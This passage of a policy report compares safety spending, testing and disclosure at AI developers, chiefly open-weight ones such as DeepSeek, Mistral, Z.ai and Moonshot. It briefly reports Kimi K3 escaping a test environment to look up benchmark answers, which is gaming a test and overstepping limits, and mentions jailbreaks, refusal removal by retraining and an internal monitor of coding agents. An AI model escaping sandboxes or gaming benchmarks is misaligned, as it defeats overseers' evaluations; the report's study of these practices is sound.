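Z.ai, which at the time released the weights of its best model, was the only company to give a number of staff, but its answer of "10+" could mean 11 people or 60. The survey gave interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as an example of the research it covered. Z.ai described more immediate product work, such as preventing jailbreaks and building filters. Anthropic did not say how many interpretability researchers it has, and even if it had, comparing them with Z.ai's staff would mean comparing different jobs.

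A company's total workforce is easier to estimate than its safety staff. Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the latest 12 months. If that period ended in September, revenue was at least $33 billion, which implies a workforce of about 5,000 or more. The number of those employees who work on safety is still unknown.

Participation hasn't improved much since the previous edition, when five of eight companies answered the survey (Fortune, 2025). The gaps especially limit this comparison. Of the four developers that were releasing the weights of their most capable models in mid-2026, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't reply and the index didn't cover Moonshot. A company might have many reasons to ignore a survey, so a missing reply isn't evidence of a small team, but it means that Z.ai's vague answer is the only one from this group.

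### Two invented budgets

Suppose two companies did publish everything. Company A is a closed developer and Company B is an open-weight developer. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| | A (closed) | B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | 20 | 20 |
| Testing | 15 | 25 |
| Deployment-side safeguards | 45 | 5 |
| Safety research | 20 | 10 |
| **All safety spending** | **100** | **60** |
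| Safety spending without deployment | 55 | 55 |
| All development spending | 2,000 | 600 |
| **Safety's share of development** | **5%** | **10%** |

B's safety spending is 40% lower than A's but makes up twice as large a share of its budget. If deployment-side safeguards are excluded, the two companies spend the same amount on safety.

Leaving out deployment spending is fair for copies that other people run, but not for B's own service. If A's service handles nine times as many requests as B's, both companies spend the same amount per request and B's smaller budget is justified. If the two services handle the same number of requests, B is neglecting misuse by its customers. The budgets alone don't show which is true, so a proper comparison also needs traffic figures.

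B's share of 10% may also be misleading, because many safety tests cost about the same whatever the size of the company. A small developer can therefore show a high percentage while doing only the minimum. Both companies spend 20 on safety training, which is 1% of A's development budget and 3.3% of B's.

Safety's share of a budget also changes when development spending does. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on computing is increasing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. If A's development budget quadrupled to 8,000 while its safety spending doubled to 200, safety's share would drop from 5% to 2.5%, and A would appear less committed to safety even though it was spending more on it.

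Comparing spending by category avoids some of these problems and better suits the question. B spends 42% of its safety budget on testing and 8% on deployment-side safeguards, while A spends 15% and 45%. This fits the hypothesis that open-weight developers spend differently. B's smaller research budget fits the other hypothesis, that they spend less, but B is also a much smaller company.

### Why real accounts would be messier

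Every dollar in A's and B's budgets has one purpose and one owner, but real developers often belong to larger groups. The Future of Life Institute describes Alibaba's safety work as divided between the team that builds its Qwen models and the group's security team. If B belonged to such a group, and a security team in the cloud division spent 15 protecting B's service, the true total would be 75, but B's own accounts would still show 60. An independent start-up would have to pay for the same work itself, so it would appear to spend more on safety.

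Other safety spending also goes toward products. A company that builds a guard model can use it to protect its own service and sell it to customers, so it could reasonably record the cost as product development. The institute also credits Z.ai with building some of its safety research into products.

Testing can improve a model as well as reveal its dangers. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles to see how dangerous it could become, but a company might do much the same to build a better security tool to sell. If an auditor therefore counted only half of all testing as safety spending, A's total would fall from 100 to 92.5, a loss of 7.5%, and B's would fall from 60 to 47.5, a loss of 21%. The same rule would reduce the open-weight developer's total proportionally more because testing makes up a larger share of its safety budget.

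Some safety computing would be hard for outsiders to recognise. OpenAI told the institute that one of its most capable reasoning models, at the highest reasoning setting, reviews the work of its internal coding agents and alerts staff to suspicious actions. The cost depends mainly on how much OpenAI uses its own agents, and little on whether it releases weights. In a set of accounts, it could easily look like spending on ordinary internal computing.

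#### Costs that somebody else pays

Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models. It said that businesses decide how to adapt and run its models and "can build in the specific safety controls their context requires". If eight companies host B's model and each spends 5 on filters and monitoring, they add 40, which brings total safety spending on B's model to 100, the same as on A's.

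Whether those 40 belong in the comparison depends on its purpose. They should be included if the question is how well society protects itself against misuse of the two models, but they aren't part of B's own effort, which is still 60. The argument also assumes that the hosts do the work. Mistral said only that hosts can add safety controls, and a developer that leaves this to its customers should at least find out how many do it.

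Closed developers also leave some testing costs to others. OpenAI reported no financial ties to the British and American government testing centres or to the nonprofit METR, although it gives all its outside testers free credits to use its models. Taxpayers and donors therefore pay for some of the testing of OpenAI's products. Google DeepMind said that it pays its outside testers, whatever they conclude. Two companies could therefore receive the same two weeks of expert testing but spend very different amounts on it.

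The invented budgets leave out weight security, which makes the comparison harder still. Suppose A spends 30 on it and B, which has to guard its weights only until release, spends 10. The totals become 130 and 70, and the gap widens from 40 to 60, although B need not have neglected anything. It makes sense to report this spending on a separate line, because otherwise closed developers get credit for solving a problem that open-weight developers mostly don't have.

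### What can stand in for a budget

Without budget figures, researchers have to use other evidence. The ranking below is a judgement about how much each kind of evidence reveals about safety spending, which is a narrower question than how safe a model is.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness | Available for developers that release their best models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staffing | Roughly what a company pays for people | Leaves out computing and contractors | One vague figure, from Z.ai |
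| 2 | Disclosures | Which work a company says it did, sometimes in enough detail to estimate the cost | Unreported work is invisible | Uneven |
| 3 | Research output | How much safety work a company publishes | Misses everything unpublished | Yes, but someone has to count it |
| 4 | Outside grades | How companies compare on the same criteria | Mixes effort with openness about it | DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, but not Moonshot |
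| 5 | Model behaviour | Whether the safeguards work | Says little about what they cost | Yes, for every released model |

Staffing is the first measure to compare because it is the easiest to convert into money. At the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for each researcher, ten people cost $5 million a year, though salaries in Beijing are probably lower. But a developer's headcount excludes outside staff. Meta told the institute that eight outside organisations, including Scale AI and Deloitte, had worked on safety testing for its model, and their employees would not appear on Meta's payroll. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI, which could show how many safety researchers each is trying to hire. A similar archive for DeepSeek or Mistral would be more useful for this comparison.

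Outsiders can sometimes estimate the cost of a developer's safety work from what it discloses. OpenAI published enough about its worst-case retraining test of gpt-oss for outsiders to estimate the cost within a factor of about two. But if a company publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it tests carefully or not at all. A developer may also have a good reason to skip a test. OpenAI told the institute that it did no such retraining for GPT-5.5 because it doesn't release that model's weights.

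Research output is easy to count, but it covers only one of the six kinds of safety spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates the share of safety research among all publications on OpenAI's and Anthropic's blogs and in Google DeepMind's index. It starts from an informal ranking, common among people who work on AI safety, of how much each company devotes to the subject. Anthropic ranks first, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba tie for last. Thinking Machines, which releases its weights, ranks level with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the reputations don't simply follow release policy. The count can test the ranking only for the three companies it covers, all of which keep their best models closed. It also doesn't show how much work went into each paper.

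Grades rank lower because they depend on the higher-ranked evidence. The institute's seven reviewers judged 37 indicators from public documents and the survey answers, and each reviewer could decide how to weight the indicators. A company that spends heavily on safety but publishes nothing would probably get a poor grade. The index's advantage is that it applies the same questions to nine companies, several of which nobody else has examined so systematically.

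Model behaviour is last because it reflects spending so indirectly. A developer can copy a published method cheaply and get good refusals, or spend heavily on a method that fails. But model behaviour is the only evidence on the list that doesn't require the developer's cooperation. Anyone with enough hardware can download and test DeepSeek's or Moonshot's model, whether or not the company answers surveys. Outsiders can therefore do the most thorough testing on models from the developers whose budgets are hardest to see.

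## Do developers that release weights report less safety work?

Developers that release the weights of their best models report much less safety work than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By June 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had published no assessment of whether their flagship models could help with a biological or cyber attack. But neither had Alibaba, which keeps its best model closed, so releasing weights explains at most part of the difference.

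### What the makers of ten popular model families disclosed

Casper and colleagues searched the technical reports and model cards of ten open-weight model families for safety work. They picked the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads as of 15 October 2025, among those that had released a general-purpose model that year, and took each one's most downloaded model. They looked for five kinds of safeguard that apply to open-weight models in particular and recorded how much space each document gave them.

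| Model family | Developer | Choosing training data for safety | Tampering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | IBM | Dedicated section | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Paragraph | Dedicated paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia | Paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Paragraph | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
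| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML, a Chinese university group | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten mentioned the other three safeguards, which were tamper-resistant training, staged release and provenance methods (ways to trace where a copied or altered model came from). The paper on tampering tests is OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss.

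Casper and colleagues warn that a developer marked "no mention" may still have done the work, and that their table isn't a scorecard. They measured how much developers wrote, so a long section about a poor filter would count for more than two sentences about a good one. Some of the six developers that mentioned training data described safety training late in the process, which is easier to undo than filtering the data from the start. The count also leaves out guard models, which Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released.

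The researchers suggest that developers may not be using these safeguards, may be using them without saying so, or may be waiting for methods that work. The lack of good methods is a plausible reason to wait on tamper-resistant training, but it doesn't justify failing to test what happens when someone removes a model's refusals, since a basic test costs only about $41,000 by the earlier estimate.

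All ten developers release weights, so the differences between them must have other causes. All five American companies mentioned choosing data for safety, but only one of the five Asian developers did. LG is South Korean, so Chinese regulation can't account for the whole difference. The sample is small, and LLaDA's makers are academics who probably had fewer people to write documentation.

The same researchers checked six image and video generators, mostly ones that earlier studies had linked to deepfakes. Only the developers of FLUX and Wan reported choosing data for safety, and none reported any of the other safeguards. Developers therefore reported few safeguards even against sexual images made without consent, where Kapoor and colleagues had found that open models add considerable risk.

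The count is now a year old, and developers have started to fill some of the gaps. Moonshot has described filtering cybersecurity data, Thinking Machines has retrained its own models to stop refusing, and Z.ai planned a staged release for GLM-5.3. The count also omits Meta and Mistral and includes no closed models for comparison.

### How seven reviewers graded nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index includes both developers that release weights and developers that don't. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F against fixed standards, so a company's grade didn't depend on how its rivals did. The institute converted the grades to a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averaged them within each area, though not every expert graded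 every area, and then averaged the six areas.

| Company | Best model in June | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | Closed | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | Closed | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | D− | Yes |
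| Z.ai | Open | D− (0.88) | F | D− | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba | Closed | D− (0.87) | F | D− | C− | No |
| xAI | Closed | F (0.65) | D− | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | Open | F (0.47) | F | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | Open | F (0.33) | F | F | F | No |

(One passage in the index gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but the score of 2.28 matches the C in its table.)

Risk assessment is the most relevant area here because it covers the tests companies ran on their current flagships, not their promises. Meta, for example, reported that Muse Spark reached the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards were added. xAI published Grok 4.1's results on several biology and cybersecurity tests but didn't assign the model a risk level. In its report on GLM-5, Z.ai gave the model's score of 43.2% on a test of finding flaws in real software, but it presented the score as a measure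 of skill and didn't discuss what an attacker could do with that skill.

The highest grade was a C+. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model, though Anthropic had run such trials on the earlier Opus 4.6. These trials compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. No company had hired independent experts to check its safety evaluations.

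### Outside testers and bug bounties

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all let outsiders test their flagship models before release. OpenAI and Google each gave at least one group between two and three weeks of continuous access. OpenAI's testers could use a version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and Google's could use one without the filters relevant to their work. However, OpenAI's outside tests finished only after many of its own staff had started using the model. Outside testing matters even more before an open release.

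Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. The institute found no public mention of such testing for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, and xAI's model card didn't specify whether there had been any. Z.ai's answer is the most informative of the five because it rules out undisclosed testing.

The index's indicator doesn't count tests that outsiders run after a model's release, such as CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, but those come too late to stop the release. Casper and colleagues add that some major open-weight developers put legal or technical obstacles in the way of people who test their safeguards in good faith.

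Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, follow a similar pattern. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could use one technique to get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the company's biology questions. Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products, including cases where an AI takes harmful actions on its own. Meta pays up to $30,000, though the index is inconsistent about whether this covers dangerous behaviour by the model or only privacy and security flaws. xAI's bounty excludes the model's behaviour. The institute found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

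A prize for finding jailbreaks makes most sense for a closed service, since someone who has downloaded a model can remove its refusals without a jailbreak. But DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral also run their own services, where a jailbreak would matter. Before publishing a model's weights, they could also offer a prize for the cheapest way to make the model dangerous by retraining it.

The index also has an indicator on whether safeguards survive retraining. It lists no tamper-resistant safeguards in the released models of Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral. The evidence is weaker than that flat statement suggests, because the index links to the download pages of older models for DeepSeek and Z.ai (R1 and GLM-4.6) and to a Google search for Mistral. The index gives no finding for OpenAI's gpt-oss or Google's Gemma, but Casper and colleagues found no mention of tamper-resistant training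 for either. Together the two surveys cover 13 developers, and neither found one that had reported such training.

### Do other ratings agree?

Six months earlier, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had seen little difference between open and closed developers outside the top three. The open developers were Z.ai, DeepSeek and Meta, whose latest model was then still the open-weight Llama 4. Their overall scores averaged 1.08, the same as the average for xAI and Alibaba, which kept their best models closed. For risk assessment, Z.ai got a D+ and the other four each got a D.

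By summer, Z.ai's grade for risk assessment had dropped to an F, though the new index doesn't mention any testing that the company had stopped. Anthropic and OpenAI also dropped, from B to C+. Two of the eight winter reviewers had left, a new one had joined, and the institute doesn't tell reviewers how to weight the indicators, so some of the change may come from stricter marking. A gap of one grade between two companies means little, but the gap between the top three and the lowest group appears in both editions.

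Other ratings add only limited independent evidence. SaferAI, the nonprofit that tested GLM-5.2, rates companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. But the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade frameworks, so agreement between the two would partly reflect shared material. The institute also takes some of its evidence on safety research from another rating, AI Lab Watch. A rating of published frameworks also can't reveal much about DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, which had not published one by June.

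Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their models, including matters unrelated to safety. The institute cites the October 2023 and May 2024 editions, which came out before any of the models it graded, so they are useful as a baseline but can't confirm grades from 2026.

Paskov and colleagues found that only one of 37 open-weight model families met their testing criteria. This finding is more independent, and it agrees with the low grades for risk assessment. Like the count by Casper and colleagues, however, it includes no closed models for comparison.

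### Does releasing weights explain the low grades?

In the summer index, the three companies whose best models were open averaged 0.56 overall, and the six whose best models were closed averaged 1.63. Most of the difference comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The other three companies in the closed group, Meta, Alibaba and xAI, averaged 0.95.

xAI is the clearest counterexample to the idea that closed developers are careful. It kept its current flagship closed but still got an F overall. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in its testing, which included nothing on whether Grok could speed up AI research. xAI does have a safety framework with risk thresholds, but no procedure connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release. Reviewers also failed it on current harms, after Grok produced huge numbers of sexualised images, some of them of children.

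This shows that keeping weights private isn't enough to earn a good grade. Releasing them could still make a difference, and xAI did slightly better on risk assessment than the three open developers. A company that released its best model and got a good grade would be better evidence that release makes no difference, but the index includes no such company.

#### Country and law

The three open developers are Chinese or French, and five of the six closed ones are American. Nine companies are too few to fully separate the effect of releasing weights from the effect of country. The best available comparison is within China, where Alibaba, whose flagship is closed, scored 0.87 overall and Z.ai, whose flagship is open, scored 0.88. Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek all got an F for risk assessment.

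Legal differences may explain some of this. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large frontier developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. China has no binding national rule that explicitly covers such risks, but it requires companies to file their algorithms and carry out security assessments before launching a service. Breaking its rules can cost up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Much of that work presumably goes to regulators rather than into public reports, so Chinese companies may do more safety work than their grades suggest. But the security assessments are relevant to risk assessment only if they cover weapons and cyberattacks. A draft Shanghai standard lists biological weapons as a danger, but the tests it would require for this kind of misuse cover only cyberattacks.

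Mistral doesn't fit this explanation. It came last even though it is based in the European Union, whose Code of Practice calls on companies to test for severe risks with the best available methods and to use outside evaluators.

#### Size and distance from the frontier

Small companies can reasonably run fewer tests, but size can't explain why a company publishes none. Alibaba, which is far larger than Anthropic by most measures, got an F for risk assessment. Mistral raised €3 billion in September and could easily afford a prize like OpenAI's $25,000 one, including the staff time to check the entries.

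A company's distance from the frontier fits the grades better. The three companies at the top of the table also make the most capable models, and governments and journalists watch them closely. DeepSeek wasn't among the top ten on the Arena leaderboard when the institute chose its companies in April 2026. A company whose model is well behind may see little reason to test it for dangers that stronger models already pose.

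But that reasoning is weak for the strongest *open-weight* models. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for worst-case misuse even though it was weaker than the company's closed models. Distance from the frontier also doesn't explain xAI's safety reporting, since Grok 4.1 did about as well as other frontier models on the cyber tests that xAI published.

xAI is American, well funded and close to the frontier, and its flagship is closed, so none of the explanations so far would predict its F. The simplest remaining explanation is that its managers gave safety a low priority. The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Managers' choices may matter just as much at DeepSeek or Mistral, but there the other explanations fit too, so their effect is harder to isolate.

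#### Who answered the survey

The five companies that answered the institute's survey have the five highest overall scores. This is partly built into the index, because answering the survey is one of its 37 indicators, but that indicator would make up less than 2% of the overall score if reviewers weighted everything equally. Not answering probably lowers a company's score more by leaving reviewers with less evidence. This was the first edition in which xAI didn't answer, and its overall score dropped from 1.17 in winter to 0.65, although the image scandal also happened between the two editions.

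Z.ai did answer, so its F for risk assessment can't be due to silence and is better evidence of missing work than DeepSeek's or Mistral's low grade.

#### Indicators that suit closed services

Mistral's complaint that the index penalises open models is partly right. Besides jailbreak bounties, the index considers whether companies stop customers from undoing safeguards through retraining and whether they watermark a model's output. Both are much easier when a company runs the model on its own servers. The index also counts one advantage of open weights, which is that customers who run a model themselves can keep their data private.

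The indicators on retraining and watermarking have a limited effect on the grades, since both belong to the area of current harms. If Mistral had matched Anthropic's B− in that area, its overall score would have risen by at most 0.5, to about 0.8, still well below Meta's. Removing the unfair indicators would raise its score by less than that, because Mistral also did badly on the area's safety benchmarks.

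The complaint is weakest for risk assessment. Apart from bug bounties, every indicator in that area covers work that is at least as valuable before an open release as before a closed one. If open-weight developers merely spent their safety budgets differently, they should do well here, but DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F. This suggests that they do less safety work, at least in testing, though the evidence is firm only for Z.ai's lack of outside testing. Alibaba also got an F, which shows that a company can neglect testing without releasing the weights of its best model.

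## How do DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Moonshot organise their safety work?

DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai all failed on risk assessment in the June 2026 index, which didn't include Moonshot. The companies' own papers, model cards and announcements give more detail than the grades and cover several later releases.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's fullest account of its safety testing concerns R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The company released R1's weights on 20 January 2025, but the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, which included a safety report, did not appear in *Nature* until 17 September. Tse and colleagues cite that peer review as an example of good practice. The report came too late for anyone deciding in January whether to build on R1, and its date doesn't show whether DeepSeek ran the tests before releasing the weights.

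The safety report in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has five parts. The first describes the "risk control system" around DeepSeek's service. The other four report how R1 compared with rival models on six public safety benchmarks, and how it performed on DeepSeek's own test questions, in other languages and against jailbreaks.

The risk control system first compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, V3, with instructions for judging the risk. It withdraws the answer if V3 rates the conversation unsafe. This saves computing, because conversations without a match never reach V3. Anthropic's filters save computing in a similar way, but a keyword list is a weaker first stage than Anthropic's probe because an attacker can choose other words.

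DeepSeek tested R1 with and without these controls. It concluded that R1 was moderately safe without them, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and that its safety was superior with them. The rivals' scores include whatever filters their makers use, so a fair comparison between services uses R1 with its controls. Anyone who downloads the weights gets R1 without them. DeepSeek sensibly advised developers who build services on open models to add similar controls, but this leaves the work and the cost to those developers.

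Five months before the *Nature* paper, outside researchers were more critical of R1's safety in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). They reported that R1 gave harmful responses to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts, and they found some evidence that it was much less safe than V3. R1 could also write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on small models from Google and Meta. The researchers weren't surprised, because R1 had not had extensive safety training. DeepSeek had done some, rewarding harmless answers in the last stage of training.

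DeepSeek also acknowledged in the *Nature* paper that better reasoning makes a jailbroken model's advice more practical, and that further training can weaken a public model's safeguards. The five parts of the safety report mostly test whether R1 responds safely, and none measures the effect of further training.

DeepSeek had published no assessment of V4's dangerous capabilities by June, two months after V4-Pro came out. Being far behind the frontier would hardly justify this, at least in cybersecurity. According to a comparison table Z.ai published in August, V4-Pro finds 83.3% of the known software flaws in a test called CyberGym, half a percentage point less than Anthropic's Fable 5. Finding a flaw is the first step in an attack, though it is easier than exploiting one.

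DeepSeek's reasons for openness have little to do with safety. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping technology closed gives a company only a temporary advantage, and that openness helps attract talented staff. In the R1 safety report, DeepSeek says that open sharing spreads advanced technology but also creates risks of misuse.

### Mistral

Mistral's approach follows from its view that safety depends mainly on how a customer uses a model. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act in 2023, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying models. The company applied the same argument to safety work in its recent reply to the Future of Life Institute's index, saying that businesses can build in the controls they need.

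Mistral does supply some of those controls. In November 2024 it launched a moderation service that sorts text into nine categories, including violence and self-harm but also legal and financial advice, which a bank might want its chatbot to avoid. The service runs on Mistral's computers, but customers can run Shieldstral, Mistral's guard model, on their own machines. Both products help a customer decide which conversations to allow, but they don't measure whether the model behind them knows enough to help with a weapon.

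In May 2024, Mistral was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Sixteen months after that deadline, Mistral had not published a framework.

Mistral also signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, a company that offers a model with systemic risk must write a safety framework and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and the tests it ran. It has to publish a summary only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral may therefore be running tests that it reports to regulators but not to the public. This is the most charitable explanation for its F in risk assessment,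 but outsiders can't check it. These duties apply to Large 4 only if it counts as a model with systemic risk, which depends largely on how much computing was used to train it.

The main safety result for Large 4 is its 96.6% refusal rate on malicious cyber requests. About one such request in 29 gets through, so a company that hosts the model probably needs a filter as well.

Mistral gives the specialised cybersecurity variant only to selected partners, which shows that it considers some abilities too risky, or perhaps too valuable, to publish. But an attacker with Large 4's weights can try to train a similar variant. The restriction's protection depends on how hard that is, which a worst-case fine-tuning test would measure.

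### Z.ai

Z.ai changed its release practice a good deal in the summer of 2026. It released GLM-5.2 in June under the permissive MIT licence and promised "technical access without borders" in the model card, as quoted by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It published no safety framework for the model and didn't answer TechCrunch's questions, according to The Next Web.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted time to run tests and strengthen the controls.

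| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Develop attacks on real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Exploit flaws in 869 tasks | 39 solved | 130 solved | 293 solved |

GLM-5.3 was already level with the best closed models at finding flaws. It was still well behind them at exploiting flaws, but it had improved much more at this over its predecessor, which has the same base model.

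Z.ai has described the source of its model's cyber capability in two ways that don't quite fit together. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, it calls the capability "emergent" and says that it developed faster than expected as training grew. But Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Perhaps the practice covered finding flaws, and the skill at exploiting them grew with it. Even so, Z.ai had some reason to expect that training the model for security work would also make it better at attacks.

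#### Two weeks of vetted access

During the delay, selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* confirms that Z.ai then published the weights as promised.

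This was a real change from GLM-5.2, but it is harder to judge how much it improved safety. The model card gives capability scores and detailed notes on how Z.ai kept the model from cheating in its benchmarks, but it names no partners and reports none of their findings. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.ai, write that the company published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Their source is Z.ai's statement of 14 August, the day of the announcement, which can only have described a plan.

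Z.ai also fixed the length of the delay in advance. A bad result could still have extended it, but the company evidently didn't expect one. Two weeks gives defenders little time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

Z.ai's main argument for releasing such a model is nonetheless that it helps defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote. "It must also have an open shield." It offered to have a GLM model scan the code of open-source projects for bugs, and reported that its GLM models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including some in the Linux kernel. IlSoftware.it describes more than 1,000 of these as medium to high severity, while Axios describes them as high and critical. No independent party has confirmed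 the figures. If they are roughly right, Z.ai has done useful security work for other people, which also advertises its model.

#### What Z.ai tells those who run the weights

Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights are public. The model card explains how to install the model and adjust how long it reasons, but gives no advice on filters, monitoring or prohibited uses. Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads in a month and listed 37 compressed versions but only three retrained ones. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights and is expensive to retrain, so the low number is unsurprising, though people who retrain a model for crime are unlikely to list it.

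GLM-5.3's licence does more for safety than its model card. According to IlSoftware.it, companies that sell access to the model and earn more than a set amount must undergo a security review by Z.ai. GLM-5.2's MIT licence had no such condition. A review could give Z.ai some influence over the safeguards on large commercial services, where most ordinary customers would use the model. The requirement doesn't affect private copies, and it may also keep big rivals from reselling the model.

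Z.ai first offered the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion weights, anonymously on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha. After it became popular, the company confirmed that the model was its own and released the weights under the MIT licence.

#### Does the framework bind Z.ai?

The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI followed in November 2026. It sets out the risk zones and worst-case tests described earlier, but it doesn't commit Z.ai to using them. It is worded as advice throughout, with phrases such as "we recommend" and "developers should", and is addressed to open-weight developers in general, who can choose whether to follow it. It doesn't say who at Z.ai would put a model in a zone, or what happens if the company ignores the result.

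Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the same Seoul commitments as Mistral, including the one to publish a framework by February 2025. Its new document arrived 21 months late and is weaker than the Seoul commitments, because they commit each signatory to its own limits.

A non-binding framework can still influence a developer, because critics can hold the developer to it. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests with adversarial retraining "a necessary step for open-weight release". The GLM-5.3 model card includes no such test. If Z.ai publishes results from one with the GLM-5.4 weights, that would be good evidence that the framework has changed what the company does.

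Z.ai's safety research is hard to separate from that of Tsinghua University, where the company began. The GLM-5 technical report lists among its many authors Minlie Huang, a Tsinghua professor whose group has published safety benchmarks such as SafetyBench. Z.ai has a respectable safety research record if this work is credited to the company, but if it is credited to the university, Z.ai benefits from research that it may not have paid for.

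### Moonshot

Moonshot sells access to a model for a week or more before it publishes the weights, which has given outsiders a chance to test one model before its weights were released. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. The British and American government testing centres published a joint assessment on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), and the weights followed in late July (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*).

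According to CAISI, K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Since the weights weren't public yet, the testers must have used a copy that Moonshot was running or had given them. If it was the ordinary service, neither the model's refusals nor any filter around it prevented the attempts, and open weights can't explain the failure. Moonshot released the weights within days of the assessment anyway. In August, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

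#### Cutting the hacking data

Moonshot took more care with K3.1 Pro. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains that the company removed cyber material from its reinforcement learning tasks and from the text for mid-training, a stage between general training and final tuning, but kept general coding. It then compared the model with a version trained without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives most of the results from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real flaws. The GLM-5.3 figure comes from the company's own table.

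| Model | Tasks solved | Weights public |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | No |

The cuts prevented about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Most of the remaining improvement presumably came from better general coding, which Moonshot did not want to remove. But without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have been the best open-weight model on this test, and with them it comes second to V4.1-Flash. An attacker who already has V4.1-Flash therefore gains little from K3.1 Pro, assuming that Moonshot ran its rival's model properly. All the figures are Moonshot's own.

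This agrees with Moonshot's stated goal. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company doesn't want its open releases to push the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability any further. Constantin takes this frontier to be what freely available models can already do. If it also includes closed models, Moonshot could release something far more dangerous than any existing open-weight model and still meet its goal. On either reading, the limit rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, so DeepSeek, which has announced no such goal, partly determines how far Moonshot can go.

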